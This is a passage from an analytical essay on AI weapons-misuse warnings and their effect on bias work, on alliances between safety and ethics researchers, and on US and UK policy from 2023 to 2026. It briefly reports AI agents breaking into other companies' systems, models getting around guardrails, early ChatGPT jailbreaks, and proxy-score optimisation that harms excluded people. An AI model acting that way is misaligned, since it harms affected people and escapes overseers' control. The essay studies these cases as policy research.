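Britain offers the best support for the thesis. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said in a statement, quoted in part in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His first examples were chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

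Here attention really was limited, because the institute had only one budget and one staff. A minister set its priorities, putting weapons first and ruling out work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

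How much the institute gave up is less clear. Kyle said its work "won't change", but his department's press release (DSIT (2025)) called the announcement a "reset". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in Fortune (2025) that the focus had been on security "from the start". In the same article, Meyer (2025) recalled that the institute had also had "a partial focus" on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. If Hogarth was right, the government mostly stated a priority the institute had always had. Less would then have been lost in 2025, but bias would have come second since 2023.

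The institute still worked on some present harms. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the making of child sexual abuse images, and Kyle's letter mentioned fraud. People were already committing both crimes. The government therefore separated harms that were matters for the police and security services from those that were not, such as a biased hiring program. The distraction thesis, which sets future catastrophe against present harm, does not describe this division well.

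### Weapons warnings or a new president?

The weapons warnings alone can't explain the timing. Britain had founded the institute in 2023 because of dangers such as weapons and loss of control, and for more than a year its staff worked on societal risks as well. But American politics had changed in the weeks before the announcement. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January, and three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Kyle also gave an economic reason, saying the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The government announced an agreement with Anthropic at the same time.

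Britain's own change of government is a less likely cause, because Labour took office in July 2024 and did not rename the institute until seven months later.

In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order in full. The duty to report tests for bioweapons ended along with the guidance on civil rights and the best practices for employers. An order published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January then required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. If fear of weapons had been pushing civil rights aside, one would expect the weapons provisions to have survived, at least at first.

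The Trump administration later treated weapons risks and social harms differently. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among its concerns. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk. The president's supporters had objected to such work as left-wing politics long before the warnings about AI weapons, and would have wanted to end it even without warnings such as Dario Amodei's testimony.

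The change of government in Washington caused most of the cuts there and probably prompted some of those in London. The weapons warnings had more influence on which work the governments kept. Officials could stop studying bias and still claim to take the dangers of AI seriously, because they could point to bioweapons and cyberattacks. Kyle's department did this when it reserved the phrase "most serious risks" for the work it was keeping.

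Whether that hurt people harmed by biased software depends on what would have happened without the warnings. A government that wanted growth and good relations with Trump might have kept the bias work if it had nothing else to call AI safety, or it might have closed the institute. Closure seems more likely, since fear of catastrophe was the main reason the institute existed. On that view, the warnings created a place for British research on bias before making that research easy to drop.

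### A test of weapons warnings

Most of this evidence concerns extinction, and a warning about weapons could affect people differently. Hoes and Gilardi defined the existential narrative as a story about AI systems that escape human control, and gave no group a message solely about weapons. Grunewald tracked searches about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues count AI-made weapons as one path to extinction, but don't treat weapons separately when they discuss distraction.

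Weapons warnings might distract less than extinction warnings because they resemble present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyberattacks among the near-term security risks, so it considered AI hacking a problem that deserved attention now.

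Weapons warnings might also distract ministers more than extinction warnings do, because it is clearer who should handle them. A minister who hears that AI could help a terrorist has a home office, a defence laboratory and an intelligence service, all with staff who can be moved from other work. The threat of extinction has no obvious department, so the minister may do nothing. If so, experiments with extinction headlines could miss distraction caused by weapons warnings.

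A survey experiment could test this by having each group read either a message about weapons, loss of control or present harms, or an unrelated story about AI. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among bias, labour, surveillance, weapons and matters unconnected with AI. The researchers should ask again some weeks later, and include legislative staff as well as the public. Judging by the June study in Zurich, they would also need a large sample. The smallest shift that study could reliably detect was about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and detecting a shift half that size would take about four times as many people in each group.

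For institutions, the fellowships that Politico investigated come close to an experiment, because the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows working on AI or biosecurity in some congressional offices and not in others. Researchers could compare what members in both groups did about bias, labour and surveillance before and after the fellows arrived, by counting their bills, their hearing questions and the subjects they assigned to staff. Offices that asked for a biosecurity fellow were probably already interested in biosecurity, so researchers would have to match them with offices that had shown similar interests. If members with fellows then did less about present harms than similar members without them, that would be the evidence from Congress that Venkatasubramanian's claim has lacked since 2023.

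## Did the weapons framing cost safety advocates allies?

Safety advocates, who want AI policy to put preventing catastrophes first, probably lost few allies over the weapons framing, because their most hostile critics had fallen out with them before 2023. Their quarrel with critics focused on AI's present harms was mostly about money, status and a philosophy of the far future, and had little to do with weapons. The framing probably did more damage among people who defend open models, since fear of misuse is the main argument for stopping the public from downloading those models.

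### What they already agreed on

Safety advocates had potential allies to lose in the spring of 2023, because they and their critics wanted some of the same things and neither side trusted the companies to police themselves. The pause letter that so annoyed the critics also called for auditing and certification of AI systems, liability for the harm they cause, and new regulators. In DAIR's reply, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-writers called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

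Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House had already included independent audits in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination among the things a safe system must avoid. In their Schneier on Security essay on the factions in the debate, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed compulsory transparency while companies are developing AI and legal standards for how people then use it. They wrote that the left and the right could both agree on this.

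Lawmakers could write a law from this list without settling which danger is worst. The law would let inspectors in, require developers to publish what they trained on, and let injured people sue.

The two sides agreed less on the details. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from AI ethics, the academic field of most present-harms critics, with 1,780 from AI safety. Both fields worried about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. But ethics researchers mainly saw governance as a way to decide who is liable, while safety researchers more often wanted it to make systems reliable. Ethics researchers traced training data to find stolen or abusive material, while safety researchers did so to learn what a model had memorised. Their skills also differ, and an auditor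 who can find bias in a lending program may not know how to test a model's knowledge of virology. So the alliance possible in 2023 was about powers to inspect, disclose and sue, and the two sides would still have argued over where to use them first.

### Who gets invited

The case that the weapons framing did damage starts with whose expertise counts. A minister worried about a pathogen or a cyberattack on a power company will call security officials, biologists and the labs. People who were wrongly refused loans by a program seem to have nothing to add.

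Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House blueprint, raised a version of this objection in a July 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?" According to a note from Lazar's research group, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI together with the social systems around it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes their claim that advanced digital technologies, left unchecked, serve "power and profit at the expense of human rights". They were objecting to a research programme that treated safety as an engineering problem, and someone could share that objection and still worry about bioweapons.

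Critics of the Bletchley summit also complained about who was invited. Two days before it, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak calling it "a missed opportunity". The main signatories, listed in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to people fired by an algorithm, unfairly profiled for loans or living under biometric surveillance. One signatory, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, added in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that Britain was itself increasingly using AI for surveillance.

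The passages that Cantwell-Corn quotes do not mention weapons, even though Sunak had been talking about biological weapons. Most of what the signatories wanted was also compatible with his agenda. He could have invited the unions and still spent a day on pathogens. The signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which suggests they wanted to be included. Leaving them out made opponents needlessly. But the agenda made the guest list look natural, and to that extent the framing was partly to blame.

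In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues find a deeper source of exclusion in the culture of AI safety itself. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, which sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Valenzuela and Harding explain in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) that one of its forums limits contributions to people whom the moderators judge expert, much like a journal. Such a community can move fast and recruit well, but it can also fail to notice who is missing. Ahmed and her colleagues date its growth from the early 2000s, so weapons warnings can't have created it.

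Valenzuela and Harding were reporting on a meeting of researchers from both fields that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. There Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, used an argument for worrying about AI to argue for including outsiders. He and Simon Zhuang had studied systems that maximise a score covering only some of the things their owner cares about. They proved that, under mild assumptions, pushing the score high enough eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for the owner, because the system sacrifices whatever the score leaves out. If each thing left out matters to a different person, the people nobody consulted end up worse off rather than just missing the benefits.

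A government that judged AI safety only by tests for weapons would be relying on this kind of incomplete score. Some of the audience doubted how well the proof fits real systems, because it assumes that the things people value are independent of one another. If reducing one harm also reduces another, the excluded group may do fine.

The most direct evidence against the weapons framing comes from Albergotti's article. In March 2024 a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what "safety" should cover. One attendee worried that a broad definition would mix political subjects such as content moderation with supposedly non-political ones such as bioweapons, and that conservatives would then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". The weapons risk had become a reason to keep bias researchers at a distance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about extinction for more than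 a decade, also wanted the problems to have separate names. He suspected that bias researchers were stretching the word "safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson replied that safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British were the ones narrowing it.

### An older quarrel

In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience that he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were two names for the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström repeats the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). A few weeks after Aaronson's talk, Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accused effective altruism of driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the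 name of safety.

People also tried to mend the rift before 2023. Häggström cites a 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. In August 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI already in use could make an existential catastrophe more likely without any future superintelligence. One of their examples was surveillance systems, which shift power from citizens to the state. Their argument made surveillance, a standard concern of the critics, a concern for safety advocates too.

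Much of the hostility was about longtermism, which held that trillions of people not yet born mattered more than those harmed by software today. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, had used longtermist arguments. By 2024 he still thought them valid but no longer liked them in public debate. He reasoned that if AI might kill everyone now alive within years, talking about people thousands of years from now is a roundabout way to make the point and may suggest that the matter can wait. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh noted in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that defining safety by existential risk troubles researchers who work on safe systems but don't share that outlook.

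Money and status worsened relations between safety advocates and their critics. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to effective altruist and longtermist causes, shortly before his exchange went bankrupt. The critics had little funding by comparison, and they remembered how Google had treated Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected them from both sides. The safety people he spoke to almost never objected to work on bias. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that safety advocates were more generous. They had the prime minister's summit and most of the money, and people who are already being heard seldom need to ask others to be quiet.

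Warnings about weapons avoid several of these irritants. They don't depend on a theory about future generations or a machine with its own goals, and Lazar and two other critics had already conceded that misuse by people was the more likely danger. Häggström also speculates that critics who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to grasp a danger that kills everyone equally. If he is right, they should find an engineered epidemic easier to take seriously, because epidemics tend to be hardest on people who can't stay at home or afford a doctor.

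Misuse was also a practical problem for both camps. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander argued at the time that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared for their lives should join forces, because the companies could not control their own models. Stopping a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent is much the same task as stopping it from producing slurs.

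The evidence is mixed on whether critics found weapons warnings easier to accept. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers have paid more attention to malicious use since 2024, but the examples are deepfake impersonation, jailbreaking and cyberattacks. Papers on designing biochemical weapons appear on the safety side. Bender and Alex Hanna had treated the White House commitments to test for biological and cyber risks as more apocalyptic talk. Together, this evidence suggests that critics moved towards the safety advocates on hacking but hardly at all on biology.

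### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide by mapping who writes papers with whom. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that this share would have been about half if researchers had chosen coauthors at random.

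Part of that gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by counting safety and ethics keywords in their papers. Coauthors share their joint paper's keywords, which pushes them towards the same label whatever else they work on. For someone with only two papers in the sample, one joint paper supplies about half the evidence. The researchers compared their network with randomly relabelled versions, but this does not correct for the effect of shared papers.

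They also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that run from one field to the other. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration reflects a few people writing many papers. And 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, so the two groups don't seem to ignore each other's work.

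Roytburg and Miller pooled all the years, so their numbers show a divide but not whether the warnings of 2023 widened it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety and ethics papers year by year, using software that scores how similar two abstracts are in meaning. The fields have been growing more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. If the talk of weapons had driven researchers apart, one would expect the fields to grow less alike. But researchers who study similar things wouldn't necessarily campaign together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

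### Who campaigned together

Political campaigns are a better test, since joining one requires a group to commit itself publicly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was about as clear an example of the weapons framing as any legislature has considered. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and three sponsored this one. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was an obvious sponsor. The other two were Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against monopolies and for a guaranteed income, and Encode Justice, a youth group that started in 2020 by opposing the use of an algorithm to help decide which defendants stay in jail before trial. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was fighting the use of AI copies of its members, and the National Organization for Women both urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

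So a bill about mass casualties could attract people who had come to AI through work on bail, wages and acting, but it also put off some potential allies. Mozilla, which had signed the Bletchley letter, objected to SB 1047 together with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both distribute open models. They feared the bill would harm open development. That concern follows from the weapons framing more directly than anything in the dispute over longtermism does, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

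A much wider alliance formed in 2025 against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter opposing the ban from more than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups and technology workers' unions. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, as did Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Future of Life Institute. The Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the ban.

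Häggström had predicted something like this. He argued that safety advocates and present-harms critics are natural allies against a third camp, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down. Others had divided the camps differently. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, argued alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and against Yoshua Bengio that existential risk was not real. The philosopher Émile Torres grouped safety advocates with accelerationists, arguing that both eventually want superintelligence and disagree only about when it will be safe to build. Häggström's grouping best matched the sides in the fight over the federal ban.

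It was an easy test, though. The ban would have blocked state laws on both biased hiring software and catastrophic risk, so each group could defend its own statutes without caring about anyone else's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a platform and set their disagreements aside. Such a coalition can defeat a bill, but it would find it harder to agree on what a new regulator should inspect first.

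### If the warnings had been different

Whether the weapons framing lost safety advocates allies depends on what they would have done without it. If they had said nothing about weapons, they would most likely have talked more about machines escaping control, which the critics liked even less. Compared with that, the weapons framing may have gained them a few listeners. If they had stopped warning about catastrophes altogether, the quarrel would have faded, but they would also have lost their reason for having a movement.

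It is more useful to compare the Bletchley summit with one that gave the same warnings but invited more groups. Gebru and Bender would probably still have objected, since their objections went back to 2022 and earlier. But unions and human rights groups had played little part in that older dispute, and they were asking to be included at Bletchley. Inviting them might have won the support of organisations with millions of members while taking almost nothing away from the discussion of pathogens. Many groups of this kind were campaigning alongside safety advocates within two years anyway, so any loss of goodwill seems to have been temporary.

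The defenders of open models are the group that safety advocates most likely lost for good. They wanted transparency and distrusted the leading labs, which should have made them allies. But anyone who believes that a model could help start an epidemic has a strong reason to keep it off the internet. Safety advocates could have avoided that disagreement only by weakening the warning itself, not by being more polite.

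## Did the framing win national-security support, and on what terms?

Weapons warnings won support from people in Washington who work on national security, but mostly for government testing that companies could refuse. A few senators, citing weapons misuse, proposed binding rules on frontier models, but Congress passed none. The support also had limits for the companies. When Anthropic tried in 2026 to restrict how the armed forces used its model, the defence secretary treated the company as a threat to the supply chain.

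### The hearing that frightened Romney

Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who had circulated a private plan for licences that spring, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023. His claim was stronger than Amodei's in July. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wrote that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He expected that, without safeguards, the barriers would keep falling until one person could cause a pandemic that killed millions.

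He was less certain under questioning. In the hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he told Senator Maggie Hassan, the chair, that RAND was still "in the process of identifying what the size of that risk is today". RAND was running an experiment that compared teams with and without AI. This was presumably the Mouton study, which found four months later that chatbots gave no measurable help. The result does not strictly refute his claim that AI could already assist with pandemics, because "assisting" is a loose word. But a senator who heard that claim would hardly have guessed that the effect might be about zero.

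Alstott argued that pandemics differ from nuclear bombs because someone who knows how to build a bomb still has to find the fissile material, whereas "all of our cells are the factories for a pandemic". He therefore regarded technical information as the last barrier. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed at the same session. He said the information barrier was "already extremely low", which would mean a chatbot could lower it only slightly. He also said other measures probably deserved priority, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Alstott wanted too.

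*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes Murdick as someone from a centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy who had testified "on AI's long-term risks". The article does not mention that he had doubted the bioweapon warning. His doubt counts against the assumption that the foundation's money bought support for such warnings.

The article also says Alstott's message landed "with its intended audience", citing Mitt Romney's remark about the fright in his soul. But the testimony confirmed a fear Romney already had. In his opening statement, before any witness spoke, he said he was "more terrified" about AI than hopeful. His later remark was also about all three witnesses, and the first, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had talked about cheap drones and forged video as well as pathogens.

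Romney did lack a plan. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and asked who in government should be in charge. Alstott had brought six requests:

1. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips should report them to the government, secure them and vet their customers.
2. Developers should protect any model trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft.
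3. Independent assessors should examine such models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.
4. Companies and agencies should have a legally protected way to share safety problems.
5. Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should vet their customers.
6. Suppliers should screen all but the shortest pieces of DNA for dangerous sequences.

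Most of these would have been binding, which makes the list a fair measure of what the security argument later achieved.

### A licence for four dangers

On 16 April 2024 Romney published a framework with Jerry Moran, Angus King and Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, justified the framework by warning that terrorists and foreign adversaries might one day use advanced AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It described the proposal as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks.

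The proposal followed the three stages in Alstott's testimony: hardware, training and release. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, would require a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Officials could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. They would consider only whether the developer had adequate safeguards against the four kinds of weapon.

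That restriction made the proposal easier to defend, and it excluded other dangers. An official could refuse to license a model because it might help a poisoner, but not because it discriminated or might escape its owner's control. Safety advocates noticed the second omission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, praised the senators in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and asked them to add loss of control. It pointed out that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. So the weapons framing had won over the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, but to a proposal that omitted the danger MIRI was founded to prevent.

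The senators turned the framework into a bill that December, with Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) cites the September 2023 hearing among its findings. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $50 million, under an official experienced in national security. Developers would have had to test their largest models before release and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and forbidden the release. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and a company that broke the Act's other rules could have been fined $1 million a day.

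The bill also addressed a sceptics' complaint about the bioweapon evidence. The office would have had to establish a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do towards a weapon *without* a frontier model. Developers' tests would, in effect, have had to measure uplift, the increase over that baseline. Amodei's testimony had not included this comparison.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the bill the first federal one to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems. The senators introduced it on 19 December, when Romney was retiring and that Congress had fifteen days left, and it died with the session. The bill is evidence that the security argument could bring Republicans and Democrats together behind a power to ban models, but only five senators signed on, at a time when doing so carried little political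 risk.

### What outlasted the change of president

President Biden had meanwhile acted without Congress, signing the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the American AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the industry's main contact for testing models before release. Within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute was to test at least two frontier models for their ability to help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) would develop classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

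Weapons misuse was the most prominent reason for the testing, though Biden's officials took a broader view than the senators. The institute was also to check whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own, which is close to loss of control. Its voluntary tests could cover discrimination and privacy "as appropriate". If it found a serious danger, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not stop a release.

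Donald Trump soon revoked Biden's main executive order on AI but left NSM-25 formally in force for more than 16 months. The institute also survived, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, yet the centre had little left to do besides national security. It had dropped its work on bias, as the British institute had four months earlier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that major developers have voluntary agreements with CAISI to test models before release, chiefly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

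The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows that testing and deregulation could coexist. The plan promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It also put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, citing cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

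The plan's firmest biosecurity proposal would require institutions with federal research money, not AI companies, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Alstott and Murdick had both favoured screening. It makes sense whether or not chatbots help attackers, because anyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence has to obtain the DNA.

Policy changed again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, mainly about cybersecurity, that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The NSA decides which models qualify. Officials may have a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) notes that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the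 order expressly creates no compulsory licensing or advance approval, whereas Romney's bill would have given the government 90 days and a veto.

The earlier warnings may have done little to bring this about. Klare attributes the administration's new caution to Mythos, to models that got around their guardrails, and to quarrels over how much control companies should have. He also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying in February that politics had shifted his way "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". If he is right, three years of testimony mattered less than one model that could find flaws in everyone's software. The warnings may still have helped by leaving the government with a testing centre whose staff already knew what to look for.

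The moves of autumn 2026 brought more attention but no new binding duties. On 4 October, days after six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise him and that its subjects include biosecurity and the water supply. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI and did not indicate what authority the group would have. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from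 Congress.

By then weapons misuse was no longer the main source of alarm. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* links the rise in concern to agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken into other companies' systems, which is a loss-of-control problem. Trump was setting up the force to study AI's dangers, though the article notes that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

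| Measure | Was weapons misuse the stated reason? | Did it bind AI developers? | What happened to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | One of several | Yes, to report | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Senate framework and bill, 2024 | The only one | It would have | Died with that Congress |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | The main reason for testing | No | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
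| CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | No | Continued a Biden institute under a new name |
| Testing in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | No | No change of president since |
| Order on early access, June 2026 | Chiefly cyberattacks | No | No change of president since |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | One of several | Not so far | Has yet to report |

Republicans may have kept testing because it concerned weapons, or because it was voluntary for the companies and placed little burden on them. The record suggests that it needed both advantages. Trump revoked Biden's duty to report bioweapon tests, which concerned weapons but was compulsory. The institute's voluntary work on discrimination, which did not concern weapons, also disappeared. These cases are few and differed in other ways, but they suggest that calling a rule national security was not enough to save it. The binding American laws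 on frontier models came from California and New York.

Voluntary testing is more useful than it sounds, however, because a government laboratory with its own biologists and hackers can check a company's claims, as the British institute did with Mythos. The senators who heard Amodei in 2023 could not check what he told them. The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies can refuse access.

### The use that the tests left out

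In the same month as Biden's memorandum, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, present-harms critics with ties to the AI Now Institute, raised a different objection to the weapons framing. They argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that officials had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected armed forces' own use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

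This is a better argument than the distraction thesis of 2023. The earlier critics had compared a speculative catastrophe with biased software, and a minister could reply that the catastrophe, however unlikely, would be far worse. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker compared one use of AI to kill people with another, and theirs was already happening. Their leading examples were Israeli systems used in Gaza. The magazine +972 had reported in April 2024 that one of these, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. Those figures imply some 3,700 people wrongly marked. (The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.)

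They then argued that commercial language models made the problem worse. Developers train these models on large amounts of text that include personal information, and nobody can reliably stop the models from using it. The models can therefore help to find and track people, and an adversary can use them as easily as the Pentagon can, because companies sell access widely and some publish their models. Building the same models into military systems also gives an enemy new ways to attack. Someone who plants false or malicious text on the public internet may be able to influence a model that later learns from it, and so affect a military system without breaking into a military network.

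On this view, the rules prompted by the weapons warnings would miss the danger. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers the largest models, but a much smaller one can sort surveillance data. Tests for biological knowledge don't measure whether a system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The three critics concluded that it might be necessary to keep commercial models, and the personal data in them, out of military systems altogether.

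NSM-25 supports part of this. Biden's officials wrote that the AI Safety Institute's responsibilities "do not extend" to judging AI that the government might use for national security. They left that job to the agencies that wanted to use it. The Senate bill was stricter and would have barred the new office from requiring tests for anything but the listed weapons. Under both, government testers would assess what a terrorist could do with a model, but no one outside the armed forces would assess its military uses.

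Defenders of the memorandum could answer that it did address military use. A large part of NSM-25 concerns the government's own AI, and it told defence and intelligence officials to review their policies on personal data, algorithmic bias and civil liberties. A companion framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It is also reasonable to keep a civilian institute away from classified targeting systems, because its staff may not be cleared to see them. But this defence depends on agencies policing themselves, so it answers the charge that the memorandum ignored military use better than the charge that it left that use poorly supervised.

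The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that the weapons warnings crowded out a debate on military AI, which assumes there was a debate to crowd out. The Pentagon contract that Whittaker helped Google's staff oppose dates from 2017, years before anyone worried that chatbots could help people make anthrax. Secrecy and rivalry with China would probably have kept Congress quiet about military AI even without Amodei's warnings.

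Their remedy of keeping chatbots out of the army also has a gap, because it would not have affected Lavender, which was not a commercial chatbot by any published account. Armies that cannot buy a model can build one, and outsiders would then know even less about it.

The repeal of NSM-25 in June 2026 is stronger evidence for the critics than anything available when they wrote. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". This removed Biden's limits on what the government might do with AI, while testing for what terrorists might do with it continued under CAISI.

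Trump did replace them with other limits. He told national-security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Klare reads the memorandum as a sign of caution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, disagrees, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC has the stronger case on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

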